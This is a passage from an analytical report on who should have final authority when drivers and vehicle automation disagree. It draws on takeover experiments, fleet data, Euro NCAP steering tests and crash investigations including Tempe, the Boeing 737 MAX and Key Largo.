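*Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 32 drivers in which time pressure also mattered. Sharing control during the takeover made driving safer on average. But when another vehicle braked suddenly, sharing control increased the differences between drivers, mainly because some found the shared steering mentally demanding. The system could therefore make some drivers worse in an emergency even if average performance is good.

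Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers who continuously shared the steering with the automation did better than those who switched between supervising and driving manually. These results support shared control during ordinary driving. They are weaker evidence about overrides, because a driver who overrides the automation has just decided to go somewhere other than where it is steering.

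Gradual handover might work better if the automation helped the driver towards the new goal. *Predictive shared steering control for driver override in automated driving* (2019), a simulator study, presents a two-layer design. The upper layer detects that the driver wants to change lanes. The lower layer then helps with the lane change instead of pulling the car back. It uses model predictive control, which repeatedly calculates the best steering for the next moments within set limits.

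*MPC-based shared steering control for automated driving systems* explains how a related controller transfers authority. At each step, the controller minimises a cost function, which keeps the car in its lane while the driver does nothing. When the driver takes over, the software changes the function's weight and the steering limits so that control passes smoothly. The driver can still feel a warning of possible hazards through the wheel.

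Such a design could avoid the struggle that Maggi and colleagues observed, provided the software correctly infers what the driver intends. If a driver swerves briefly around debris and the software mistakes this for a lane change, its help could carry the car too far, and the driver would have to override that too.

In 2026, George and colleagues tested a more demanding form of disagreement, in which drivers repeatedly overtook on a two-way road with oncoming traffic while the automation followed a prerecorded path. Drivers who wanted to pull out earlier or later had to steer against the automation, with either shared control or the threshold switch described earlier. Overtaking is a useful test because the driver has a reason to disagree, but it gives drivers more time than a collision emergency.

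### Control in the first seconds

Drivers can take over very quickly and still drive badly, as the Berlin drivers did. Maggi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which drivers needed up to 15 seconds to stabilise the car's path after taking over. At 100 km/h, a car travels more than 400 m in that time.

In takeover research, the car usually asks the driver to take over. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (Ansar and Farooq, 2024) also included takeovers that drivers chose to make. Across both kinds, 104 people made 304 attempts. Doing other tasks beforehand slowed drivers' responses to requests and significantly increased the mental demand of voluntary takeovers, so a driver who decides to intervene may not be ready to drive. Drivers with previous experience of such transitions were less likely to have long reaction times, which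 the study used as its measure of unsafe takeovers.

The averages also don't show moment-to-moment changes. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) uses a full-size simulator to record steering, braking and acceleration 60 times a second just after handover. Such data could show when an overreaction begins and how much time a car would have to moderate it. But the 41 participants were 23 years old on average, so older drivers might need different limits.

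The simulator may distort the results. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, notes that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. In one study cited in *Do you trust me?*, drivers responded faster in real traffic. Reaction times don't measure whether drivers also steer and brake more carefully when a crash could injure them.

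### From mild events to emergencies

Britten and Hankey's manoeuvre left a wide margin for error. The recorded timings suggest that the box was about 70 m away when the car began to brake. Braking at a steady 3 m/s², the car would have slowed from 72 to 40 km/h by the time the first driver intervened, with 23.5 m left. The driver could then have stopped in time by braking at 2.6 m/s². Even if neither the car nor the driver had braked for the next half second, 3.4 m/s² would have been enough.

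An emergency stop leaves no such margin. A car travelling at 100 km/h that automatically brakes at 8 m/s² for an obstacle 50 m away stops with about 2 m to spare. If the driver cancels the braking after one second and takes another half second to brake equally hard, the car hits the obstacle at about 41 km/h.

UNECE's permission to delay deactivation applies only above 5 m/s², so it covers the second case but not the first. The braking rule for automated lane keeping prevents the half-second gap because the system keeps braking until the driver brakes harder. In Virginia, any press that switched off the automation could have created such a gap.

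None of these experiments included a mistaken manoeuvre, so they measure the harm of allowing overrides but not the benefit. In Karakaya's group with normal controls, drivers had one collision in 56 correct manoeuvres. If drivers could prevent half of the crashes that faulty manoeuvres would cause, allowing overrides would reduce collisions only when more than about one manoeuvre in 30 would otherwise end in a crash. This threshold depends on a single collision and an assumed success rate, and drivers may prevent far fewer than half of these crashes.

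Drivers often fail to intervene when they should. *Do you trust me?* cites test-track studies of supervised automation in which some drivers hit an obstacle despite having their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Trust can keep drivers from interrupting a wrong manoeuvre as well as a correct one, so a low rate of interruptions, like the one in Virginia, is reassuring only when the automation is right.

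## Everyday use: surveys, interviews and fleet data

Emergencies like those in the experiments are rare in everyday driving. Drivers on public roads often take over from driver assistance several times in one trip, usually when no crash is imminent.

### How often drivers take over, and with which control

*Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet* (Perez, Terranova and colleagues, 2024) analysed recordings from 47 Subarus in everyday use. The cars covered 28,048 miles (about 45,000 km) with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping both on, in 20,043 stretches averaging 1.4 miles. Drivers who overrode the automation mostly used the brake or the accelerator. They rarely overrode it by steering, and Perez and colleagues think those who did were probably changing lanes without indicating.

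The method probably undercounts overrides. Perez and colleagues merged stretches of automation use less than five seconds apart, so a brief press of the accelerator could be missing from the merged data. They also inferred overrides from what the driver did just before the automation stopped, which leaves out drivers who nudged the car sideways while lane keeping stayed on.

Their review also covers an MIT study of Tesla's Autopilot by Fridman, Brown and colleagues. Drivers started 18,800 of the 18,938 disengagements it recorded. The MIT team looked for "tricky situations", which could have led to damage, injury or death if the driver hadn't paid attention, and found one for every 9.2 miles on Autopilot. The car issued 128 takeover requests, but none came ahead of a tricky situation. Drivers had to recognise these situations without help from the car, which supports the rule that driver assistance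 must always let them override it.

### Why drivers take over

*Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation* (American Press, 2021) reports from an MIT study that many drivers take over from Super Cruise, Cadillac's hands-free system, because they prefer to drive. But the MIT recordings don't include the drivers' own reasons, as Schwager, Grimm and colleagues note in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024). Researchers have had to infer those reasons from how the car moved, for example by separating braking takeovers from accelerating and evasive ones.

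Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, had road video as well. They collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. After they excluded unclear cases and those in which the driver went on to turn, change lanes or stop at a junction, 6,206 remained, or 38%. Most takeovers therefore seem to be ordinary changes of plan about which the car has no information. Delaying or filtering them would annoy drivers and prevent few crashes.

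### How often the driver was right

A takeover shows what the driver wanted, but not whether it was a good idea. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 cases that looked safety-critical, and in 323 of them the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those 323, the video showed a vehicle that the recorded signals missed, picked up late or misrepresented. The driver probably had better information than the software in these 97 cases, although the recorded signals may differ from what the manufacturer's system detected.

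Wang and Zhou also modelled how drivers brake after taking over. They used the model to simulate what a person would have done during the previous second of automated driving, and compared its looming (the closing speed divided by the gap) with the car's. For every 0.01 per second by which the car's looming exceeded the model's, the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second rose by about 20%. Drivers tend to intervene when the automation brakes later or less than a person would. Such interventions are understandable but not necessarily right, since the car might still have stopped in time.

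In all these cases the automation may have braked too little. The opposite conflict, in which a driver accelerates against automatic emergency braking, is harder to judge. Let f be the share of automatic braking that is false, and let a_F and a_R be the chances that a driver accelerates against false braking and against justified braking. The share of accelerating drivers who are right is then

P(braking false | driver accelerates) = f × a_F / [f × a_F + (1 − f) × a_R]

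Suppose, using invented figures, that half of drivers accelerate against false braking and 5% against justified braking. If half of all automatic braking interventions are false, 91% of the drivers who accelerate are right to do so, but if only one in twenty is false, the share falls to 34%. Researchers can't work out the real figures from a collection of takeovers, because it omits the braking that drivers accepted. Complaints about false braking omit it too, and they also depend on the driver's own judgement. A driver who never saw the pedestrian may sincerely report that the car braked for nothing.

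### The seconds after the driver brakes

Even a correct takeover can briefly put the car in more danger. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. They measured time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of cases, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 s after the switch-off.

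Part of this follows from the geometry. If the gap is s and the closing speed is c, time to collision rises only once the car brakes harder than the vehicle ahead by more than

c² / s

At a gap of 20 m and a closing speed of 5 m/s, the difference has to exceed 1.25 m/s². A driver whose foot has just reached the pedal may not be braking that hard yet.

The automation often switches off at about the same moment as the driver brakes or steers. In 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver acted before the system switched off, but the median lead was only 0.08 s. If the automation was already braking, a light press on the brake pedal could briefly leave the car braking less than before. The braking rule in UN Regulation 157 prevents this drop in automated lane keeping. Wang and Zhou suggest that collision-avoidance systems should keep assessing the danger while the driver's braking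 builds up. Their figures don't prove that switching off made matters worse, because drivers tend to take over when a situation is deteriorating, and it might have deteriorated just as much with the automation on.

### Steering that stays on or switches off

In production cars with cooperative steering, lane centring stays on when the driver steers within the lane, for instance to give a lorry more room. In other production cars, steering this way turns lane centring off.

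The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, surveyed 1,260 owners of both kinds of car between August 2023 and March 2024. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. At the time, Ford's and Nissan's systems were cooperative, while Tesla's and General Motors' switched off. Owners watched videos of their own make of car overtaking a pickup towing a trailer. In the hazardous version, the trailer swung from side to side before the car passed it. The table shows what owners said they would do in that situation with the system on, and whether they generally like to be involved in steering.

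| Owners | Lane centring when the driver steers | Would steer to one side of the lane | Would have no hands on the wheel | Prefer to be involved in steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Switches off | 33% | 9% | 13% |
| General Motors | Switches off | 33% | 11% | 16% |
| Ford | Stays on | 44% | 7% | 18% |
| Nissan/Infiniti | Stays on | 41% | 3% | 18% |

Mueller and colleagues adjusted for how often owners normally drove hands-free and for what they would do without the system. After these adjustments, owners of cooperative systems were 29% more likely to say they would steer to one side, and 48% less likely to say they would take both hands off the wheel. The absolute difference in hands-free driving was small, because few owners in any group said they would take both hands off. On an empty road, hands-free driving did not differ significantly.

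In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, Mueller suggests that drivers may avoid steering if they then have to reactivate the system. That is hard to reconcile with another survey result: most owners in every group, including Tesla and General Motors owners, believed that their system stayed on while they steered. Drivers could still have learned from experience to avoid steering without being able to say why, but the survey can't test that.

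The answers also vary within each kind of system. Without automation, 54% of Nissan owners said they would pass the trailer and keep to one side of the lane. With it, 41% said they would steer to one side, about the same drop as among Tesla owners. Ford owners' answers hardly changed. Something other than cooperative steering must account for part of the pattern.

Systems that switch off when the driver steers are meant to ensure that the driver always knows who is steering. De Winter and others have defended them as a way to avoid mode confusion, in which a driver mistakes one state of the automation for another. The survey weakens that defence because most owners of these cars misunderstood what happened when they steered. A driver who moves over for a lorry and then relaxes, expecting the car to resume steering, may find that nobody is steering. Cooperative steering is safer in this respect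 because it matches what most drivers already expect.

### How hard production cars resist

Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, measures how hard a driver must turn the wheel against lane centring. Its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) describes two manoeuvres at 72 km/h. In the first, the car moves to within about 15 cm of the lane's edge, as if to avoid a pothole. In the second, it crosses the edge by about 50 cm. Testers repeat the pothole manoeuvre with lane centring off and compare the peak torques.

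A car earns all five points for override torque if the driver needs no more than 2.5 N·m. Above that, the score depends on how much the system adds to the normal effort, and a system that more than doubles it earns nothing. Another 20 points depend on what the system does when the driver steers:

- The required torque must be below 5 N·m.
- Lane centring must stay on throughout the pothole manoeuvre.
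- If lane centring lets go during a partial lane change, it must resume by itself once the car is back in its lane.
- During a full lane change, it must let go and then resume in the new lane.

On the wheel of 19 cm radius used for earlier comparisons, 5 N·m corresponds to about 26 N at the rim, roughly half of what UN Regulation 79 allows. It is also 25 times the threshold in George and colleagues' simulator. Production cars can therefore filter out a light touch and still score well.

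A system that switches off whenever the driver steers can earn at most 5 of the 25 points for what Euro NCAP calls driving collaboration. A car that earns less than half of those 25 points can't earn any points for driver monitoring in its main safety rating. This gives manufacturers a commercial reason to build cooperative steering, which the UN rules allow but don't require.

Results from earlier versions of the test differed widely. The Polestar 2 earned all 25 points (Euro NCAP, *Assisted Driving 2022-Polestar 2-Datasheet*, 2022). In 2025, the Volvo EX30 earned 21 (Euro NCAP, *Volvo EX30*, 2025) and the Tesla Model S earned 1 (Euro NCAP, *Tesla Model S Autopilot*, 2025). The Tesla first resisted the driver's steering and then disengaged, so the driver has to push harder at first and then suddenly steer alone. Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted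 Driving systems* (2025) praises the Porsche Macan for smoothly balancing its own steering with the driver's.

Tesla's design choice is not new. Just Auto reported that in an earlier round, every car except the Tesla let the driver steer cooperatively around a small obstacle. Yet the Model S scored 94% in 2025 for Euro NCAP's safety backup, which includes avoiding collisions, so a car can be good at emergency intervention but poor at sharing the steering in ordinary driving.

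### What drivers say and what they do

In the IIHS survey, between 66% and 76% of owners in each group preferred to let the system handle things on its own. IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* describes another survey, in which drivers seemed to prefer features that required them to stay engaged. The results may differ because the first survey covered only people who already owned and regularly used such a system.

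Neither preference settles who should have final authority. Someone may want the car to steer all day and still insist on being able to overrule it. Mueller and colleagues asked owners who would steer better and how comfortable they felt, but not whether a car should ever be able to refuse their steering. In the hazardous scenario, 33% to 45% of owners, depending on the group, thought they would steer better than the system. These owners would probably object most to suppression, though their confidence doesn't show that they are right.

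Drivers' behavior can also differ from what they say. In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, Reagan reports that drivers who used Volvo's Pilot Assist for a month were, once used to it, over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. Just Auto's report listed Volvo among the makes that allowed cooperative steering, so that design evidently doesn't keep every driver's hands on the wheel. Cooperative steering may still help, because Reagan compared Pilot Assist with manual driving, not with a system that switches off when the driver steers.

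### Driving assessors in traffic jams

Expert drivers can explain their takeovers as they make them. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues studied eight professional assessors from the Dutch driving-test authority in real traffic jams in November 2024. Each assessor sat in the back of a Renault Espace with a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the road live, while a hidden driver in front imitated an automated lane keeping system. The assessors thought aloud and could take over by pressing two buttons.

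The car issued 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent takeover requests. The assessors almost always pressed the buttons at once and looked for the reason during or after the takeover. One assessor agreed that this had been a startle reaction. UN Regulation 157 accepts a weaker sign of intent after such a request, which makes sense for judging whether the driver means to take control. But a reflex shows only that the driver is obeying the request, not that they have understood the traffic or chosen what to do next.

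The assessors also took control 43 times without a request. They often did so before there was any emergency, because the car was driving too slowly or leaving a gap large enough for others to cut in. They also took over to change lanes and let traffic merge. The system would have allowed them to look away from the road, but they mostly kept watching it. They took over deliberately and with time to spare, so an immediate override would have carried little risk.

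The number of early takeovers is weak evidence about ordinary drivers. Some experimenters let large gaps develop, which encouraged the assessors to intervene, and thinking aloud may have made the assessors more analytical. They also knew the system was simulated. Because the hidden driver did the driving throughout, the experiment couldn't show whether the assessors would have steered or braked well after a reflexive takeover.

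### Which drivers and events enter the data

People who like to steer may choose cars that let them. Mueller and colleagues' adjustments deal with part of this problem, but owners may differ in other ways. A stronger test would randomly assign cooperative and non-cooperative software to otherwise identical cars and record what the drivers did.

Drivers also choose when to use automation. Perez and colleagues found both functions in use on only 7.2% of trips, mostly on motorways, so their override rates may not apply to city streets. Many of Wang and Zhou's recordings came from volunteers who use openpilot, driver assistance software that people can add to their cars. These volunteers are probably more interested in the technology than most drivers and may supervise it more closely.

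Crash records leave out successful overrides. NHTSA's *Naturalistic study of level 2 driving automation functions* observed 66 near-crashes and only 5 crashes, none of which caused injury or visible damage. Police records would probably contain few of these events, if any. Suppose drivers override the automation in 1,000 dangerous moments and avoid a crash in 990. The crash records would contain only the ten failures, even though overriding worked 99% of the time. They also omit drivers who left a correct automatic manoeuvre alone, so they can't be used to calculate how often trusting the automation worked.

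## Crashes and attacks in which human and machine disagreed

A thorough crash investigation can reconstruct what the person and the machine each did and how the system was designed to resolve the conflict, although crash records can't show how often overrides succeed. The machine overrode the human in the Berlin truck attack of 2016 and in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, while the human overrode the machine in Tempe in 2018 and, at least over speed, in Key Largo in 2019.

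### Berlin: brakes against an attacker

On 19 December 2016, Anis Amri drove a hijacked truck into a Christmas market in Berlin, killing twelve people and injuring at least 48. The truck stopped after 70 to 80 m. DW reports that the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung and the broadcasters NDR and WDR found that an automatic braking system had stopped it. According to FOX61, the system sensed an impact and applied the brakes. FOX61 also reports that a spokesman for the manufacturer, Scania, confirmed that the truck had such a system, as EU rules required.

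This account comes from journalists, not crash investigators, and Valley News says only that the brakes "might have" cut the attack short. An earlier theory was that the truck's Polish driver, Lukasz Urban, had fought with the attacker.

If the journalists are right, the brakes worked correctly without any information about the attacker's intent. Scania had described the system in 2013 as help for inattentive drivers, according to Global News. But a truck that has begun to hit things should stop whether its driver is asleep, confused or murderous. Blocking the driver in this situation adds almost no expected loss, so the automation can do it without detecting the driver's motive.

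Without automatic brakes, the truck would probably have gone further into the crowd. Brakes that reacted to the people ahead, before any impact, might have saved more of them.

The case is weaker evidence for hard protection in general. If drivers could not interrupt emergency braking, everyone who experienced a false alarm would be affected, and attackers are a tiny fraction of drivers. A narrower rule might be easier to justify, such as one that keeps the brakes on after a confirmed impact, when a false alarm is much less likely.

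### Boeing 737 MAX: a machine that kept repeating its mistake

The pilot Albright (2019) explains that Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which made it unstable in some rare flight conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor and pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated that the wing was close to stalling.

On 29 October 2018 that sensor gave false readings on Lion Air Flight 610 from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain commanded nose-up, and MCAS pushed it down again. According to AirInsight, the captain kept the aircraft at around 5,000 feet in this way while the first officer tried to work out what was happening. Soon after the first officer took over the controls, the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

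The pilots were right to pull the nose up, and nothing stopped them from doing so. Each correction worked for a while, and then the software acted again on the same false reading. A person who has to repeat the same correction every few seconds has final authority only until they tire or hand over to a colleague. The threshold switch in George and colleagues' simulator has a milder version of this flaw.

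Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would deal correctly with a malfunction within three seconds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The Anchorage Daily News (2019), citing the Indonesian investigators' final report, adds that the engineers had considered only a three-second activation of MCAS, which moved the trim by up to 0.81 degrees. They had not considered repeated activations or the full movement that MCAS could command. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* notes that Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed.

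The outcome also depended on the crew. According to Fortune (2018), other pilots had faced the same failures on the aircraft's previous flight and landed safely. So a crew could regain control, but a design is poor if it relies on the crew being unusually capable or lucky.

Several changes would probably have prevented the accidents while keeping automatic protection. MCAS could have compared two sensors and done nothing if they disagreed. It could also have treated the captain's first correction as evidence that its reading was wrong, and stopped. The captain's override would then have lasted, which matters more here than how quickly it took effect.

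### Tempe: a machine that waited for the human

In the next case, the human gave no input. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The timeline comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

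| Time before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down towards a phone |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discards her earlier positions at each change | Still looking down |
| 1.2 s | Recognises that a collision is imminent and starts to suppress braking | Still looking down |
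| About 1 s | Still suppresses braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Disengages | Starts to steer left |

The car hit the woman at 63 km/h. The operator braked 0.7 s later.

Uber had programmed the one-second pause deliberately. If avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s², or deceleration that increased faster than 5 m/s³, the software withheld that braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. The operator could take over during the pause, but the system did not alert them when it began. After the pause, the car braked if it could still avoid the collision within those limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually rather than braking hard to lessen the impact.

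Uber added the pause because it feared false alarms. Its records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The records don't show how many of these followed needless braking.

The operator could immediately override the system with the steering wheel or either pedal, and NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to begin a response. But the operator was streaming a television programme and had spent 34% of the driving time looking down. NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor oversight and risk assessment as contributing factors. It also noted that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and get worse as failures become rarer. Uber had nonetheless removed the second operator from its test cars about five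 months before the crash.

Removing the pause alone would have changed little. When the car detected the emergency, it was about 22 m from the point of impact and travelling at 70 km/h. The table shows the approximate impact speed if the car had started to brake at once, ignoring any delay in the brakes.

| Braking from 1.2 s before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| As it happened | 63 km/h |
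| Up to 7 m/s², building at 5 m/s³ (Uber's limits) | 56 km/h |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 20 m/s³ | 37 km/h |
| Up to 9 m/s², building at 20 m/s³ | 25 km/h |

Under Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up, the brakes would have needed 1.4 s to reach full force, longer than the time remaining. Uber raised that limit to 20 m/s³ after the crash. In the third row, the car would have hit the woman with about a third of the energy it had in the actual crash. The braking in the last row is roughly what police found the road surface allowed.

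The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. This was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between braking commands from both systems. An obvious rule would have been to follow the stronger command.

Volvo simulated what its brakes would have done in 20 variations of the woman's path and speed. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulated brakes came on 1.4 s before the original moment of impact, only 0.2 s before Uber's software recognised the emergency. Slowing the car also gave the woman time to move out of its path. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, but in a British track test, a standard XC90 also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly.

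Better perception would have helped even more. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car recognised a pedestrian at 88 m and began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. The newer software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and accounted for pedestrians walking into the road outside a crossing.

Uber removed the pause and reported no increase in false hard braking. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h), so this result is only weak evidence about the false alarms Uber had feared at 45 mph (72 km/h).

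### Key Largo: an accelerator override while the car kept steering

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a two-lane country road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot, a Level 2 system, combined adaptive cruise control with lane centring and limited the speed on that road to 45 mph (72 km/h). McGee pressed the accelerator and raised the speed to 62 mph (100 km/h), while Autopilot kept steering.

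McGee then dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

Most of these facts are undisputed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The car had detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither sounded a warning nor braked. About 66 seconds before the crash, the display had shown McGee a message that cruise control would not brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 s before impact with another visual alert, but McGee was looking at the floor.

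The two sides agreed that McGee had never pressed the accelerator more than 20% of the way, but disagreed about whether pressing it had also disabled automatic emergency braking.

#### The trial and the appeal

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla. Their lawyers argued that, regardless of how McGee was driving, the car had failed to respond when it detected the end of the road, as Insurance Journal's *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies* (2025) reports. Tesla replied that McGee was speeding, looking for a phone and "overriding the car's system", and that no technology available in 2019 could have prevented the crash, according to Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025).

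McGee's evidence helped both sides. McGee accepted responsibility for driving safely and knew the car wouldn't stop at stop signs, but believed it would stop for a parked car. In the three months McGee had owned the car, Tesla's system had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving, but Tesla had done little to restrict McGee's use of Autopilot.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla asked the judge to set the verdict aside, but in February 2026 the judge refused, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

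Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three features that the plaintiffs said the car should have had: a block on using Autopilot on such roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. It argues that such braking would cause more false alarms, and that drivers who were steering and accelerating wouldn't expect the car to take control back.

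That last argument fits the facts poorly. The district court treats it as undisputed that the car kept steering while McGee pressed the accelerator, so McGee had overridden the automated speed control but was still relying on the automated steering.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the verdict reversed or, failing that, the punitive damages cut to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That cut would leave punitive damages of about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

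#### Would another arrangement have helped?

Blocking the driver's accelerator input would probably not have been enough to prevent the crash. At 72 km/h the car would have had about half the kinetic energy, but Autopilot would still have driven it past the stop sign with nobody watching the road.

A loud warning might have helped if it had come early enough. As in the earlier stopping example, a driver who takes 1.5 s to react needs about 90 m to stop from 100 km/h, so the warning had to come at least 3.2 s before impact. Tesla's manual describes a collision warning that monitors up to 160 m ahead, a distance the car would have covered in 5.8 s. But McGee was reaching for the floor and might have needed longer than 1.5 s to react.

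If automatic braking had slowed the car at 8 m/s² from the moment Autopilot switched off, 46 m from the Tahoe, the car would have hit the Tahoe at about 22 km/h. This assumes that a 2019 car could tell that a vehicle parked beyond a junction was in its path, without braking for every parked car on a bend. Alan Moore, one of the plaintiffs' experts, never conclusively said that emergency braking should have activated.

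A better override rule would have dealt with the mismatch between speed and steering. A driver who accelerates past the system's speed limit while looking away has taken over part of the driving without doing the rest. The car could insistently ask the driver to watch the road, then slow down if the driver didn't comply. Smith argues that "when everyone is responsible, no one is responsible" and recommends a similar principle for the law on automated vehicles, under which people would be either intentionally driving or not driving.

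#### A second accelerator case

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing someone inside. The driver had switched on Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), another Level 2 system, then overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going over 70 mph (113 km/h) in a 30 mph zone, according to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026).

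A comparison of the two crashes published with Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal "Autopilot" Crash* (2026) argues that full acceleration is "active human control", unlike the overreliance in an earlier case. On this view, whether the car should have braked or cut the power is secondary.

This may be right about blame, but the driver could also have mistaken the accelerator for the brake, and the NTSB has not yet determined the cause. A design that cut the power once the car had left the road might have reduced the harm to the person in the house whether or not the driver meant to accelerate, and few drivers would have a good reason to object to it.

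### The cases compared

The table sorts the cases by whether the human was right and whether the machine prevailed.

| | Machine prevailed | Machine yielded |
|---|---|---|
| Human wrong | Berlin: the brakes reportedly stopped the attacker's truck | Key Largo: the driver overrode the speed limit while looking away. Tempe: the car waited for an inattentive operator |
| Human right | Boeing 737 MAX: the software kept opposing the pilots' correct inputs | No crash to investigate. The closest example is the previous flight of the Lion Air aircraft, which landed safely |

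Smith's slide on authority pairs the two cases in the left-hand column. The people in both acted deliberately, but the machines' information differed. The truck had apparently sensed a real impact, while MCAS was responding to a stall that wasn't happening.

The right-hand column is less clear-cut. In Key Largo the machine yielded to the driver on speed but not on steering. In Tempe the designers expected a person to act, but there was no human input for the machine to yield to.

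Another of Smith's slides, headed "Spurious Authority", lists time, expertise, information, framing and reliance. Smith doesn't explain the list there, but it fits people who have formal authority they can't use. The Tempe operator had about a second left after looking up. The Lion Air pilots didn't know that MCAS existed. McGee relied on the car to stop for parked vehicles. A stronger right to override would not have helped any of them, because they could all already act on the controls.

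### What a single case can prove

One case is enough to refute a universal rule. If the press reports are correct, the Berlin attack refutes the rule that human input should always prevail, and the Lion Air crash refutes the rule that automatic protection always should. A single case can also show that a particular failure is possible, or that a remedy was available, such as the emergency brakes already in the Tempe car.

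The choice between blocking and obeying depends on rates that no case can supply. The evidence from Berlin and Tempe doesn't show how often emergency braking opposes a driver who is right, or how many rear-end crashes Uber's one-second pause prevented. The bottom right-hand cell of the table is almost empty because investigators rarely examine successful overrides, but these events probably far outnumber those in the other three cells combined.

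The Key Largo jury decided who should pay under Florida's product liability law. Its 33% figure is a share of responsibility, not an estimate of how much safer another design would have been. The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in suits for damages. An appeals court could overturn the Key Largo verdict on a point of law, but that wouldn't change what the car detected or how late it warned its driver.
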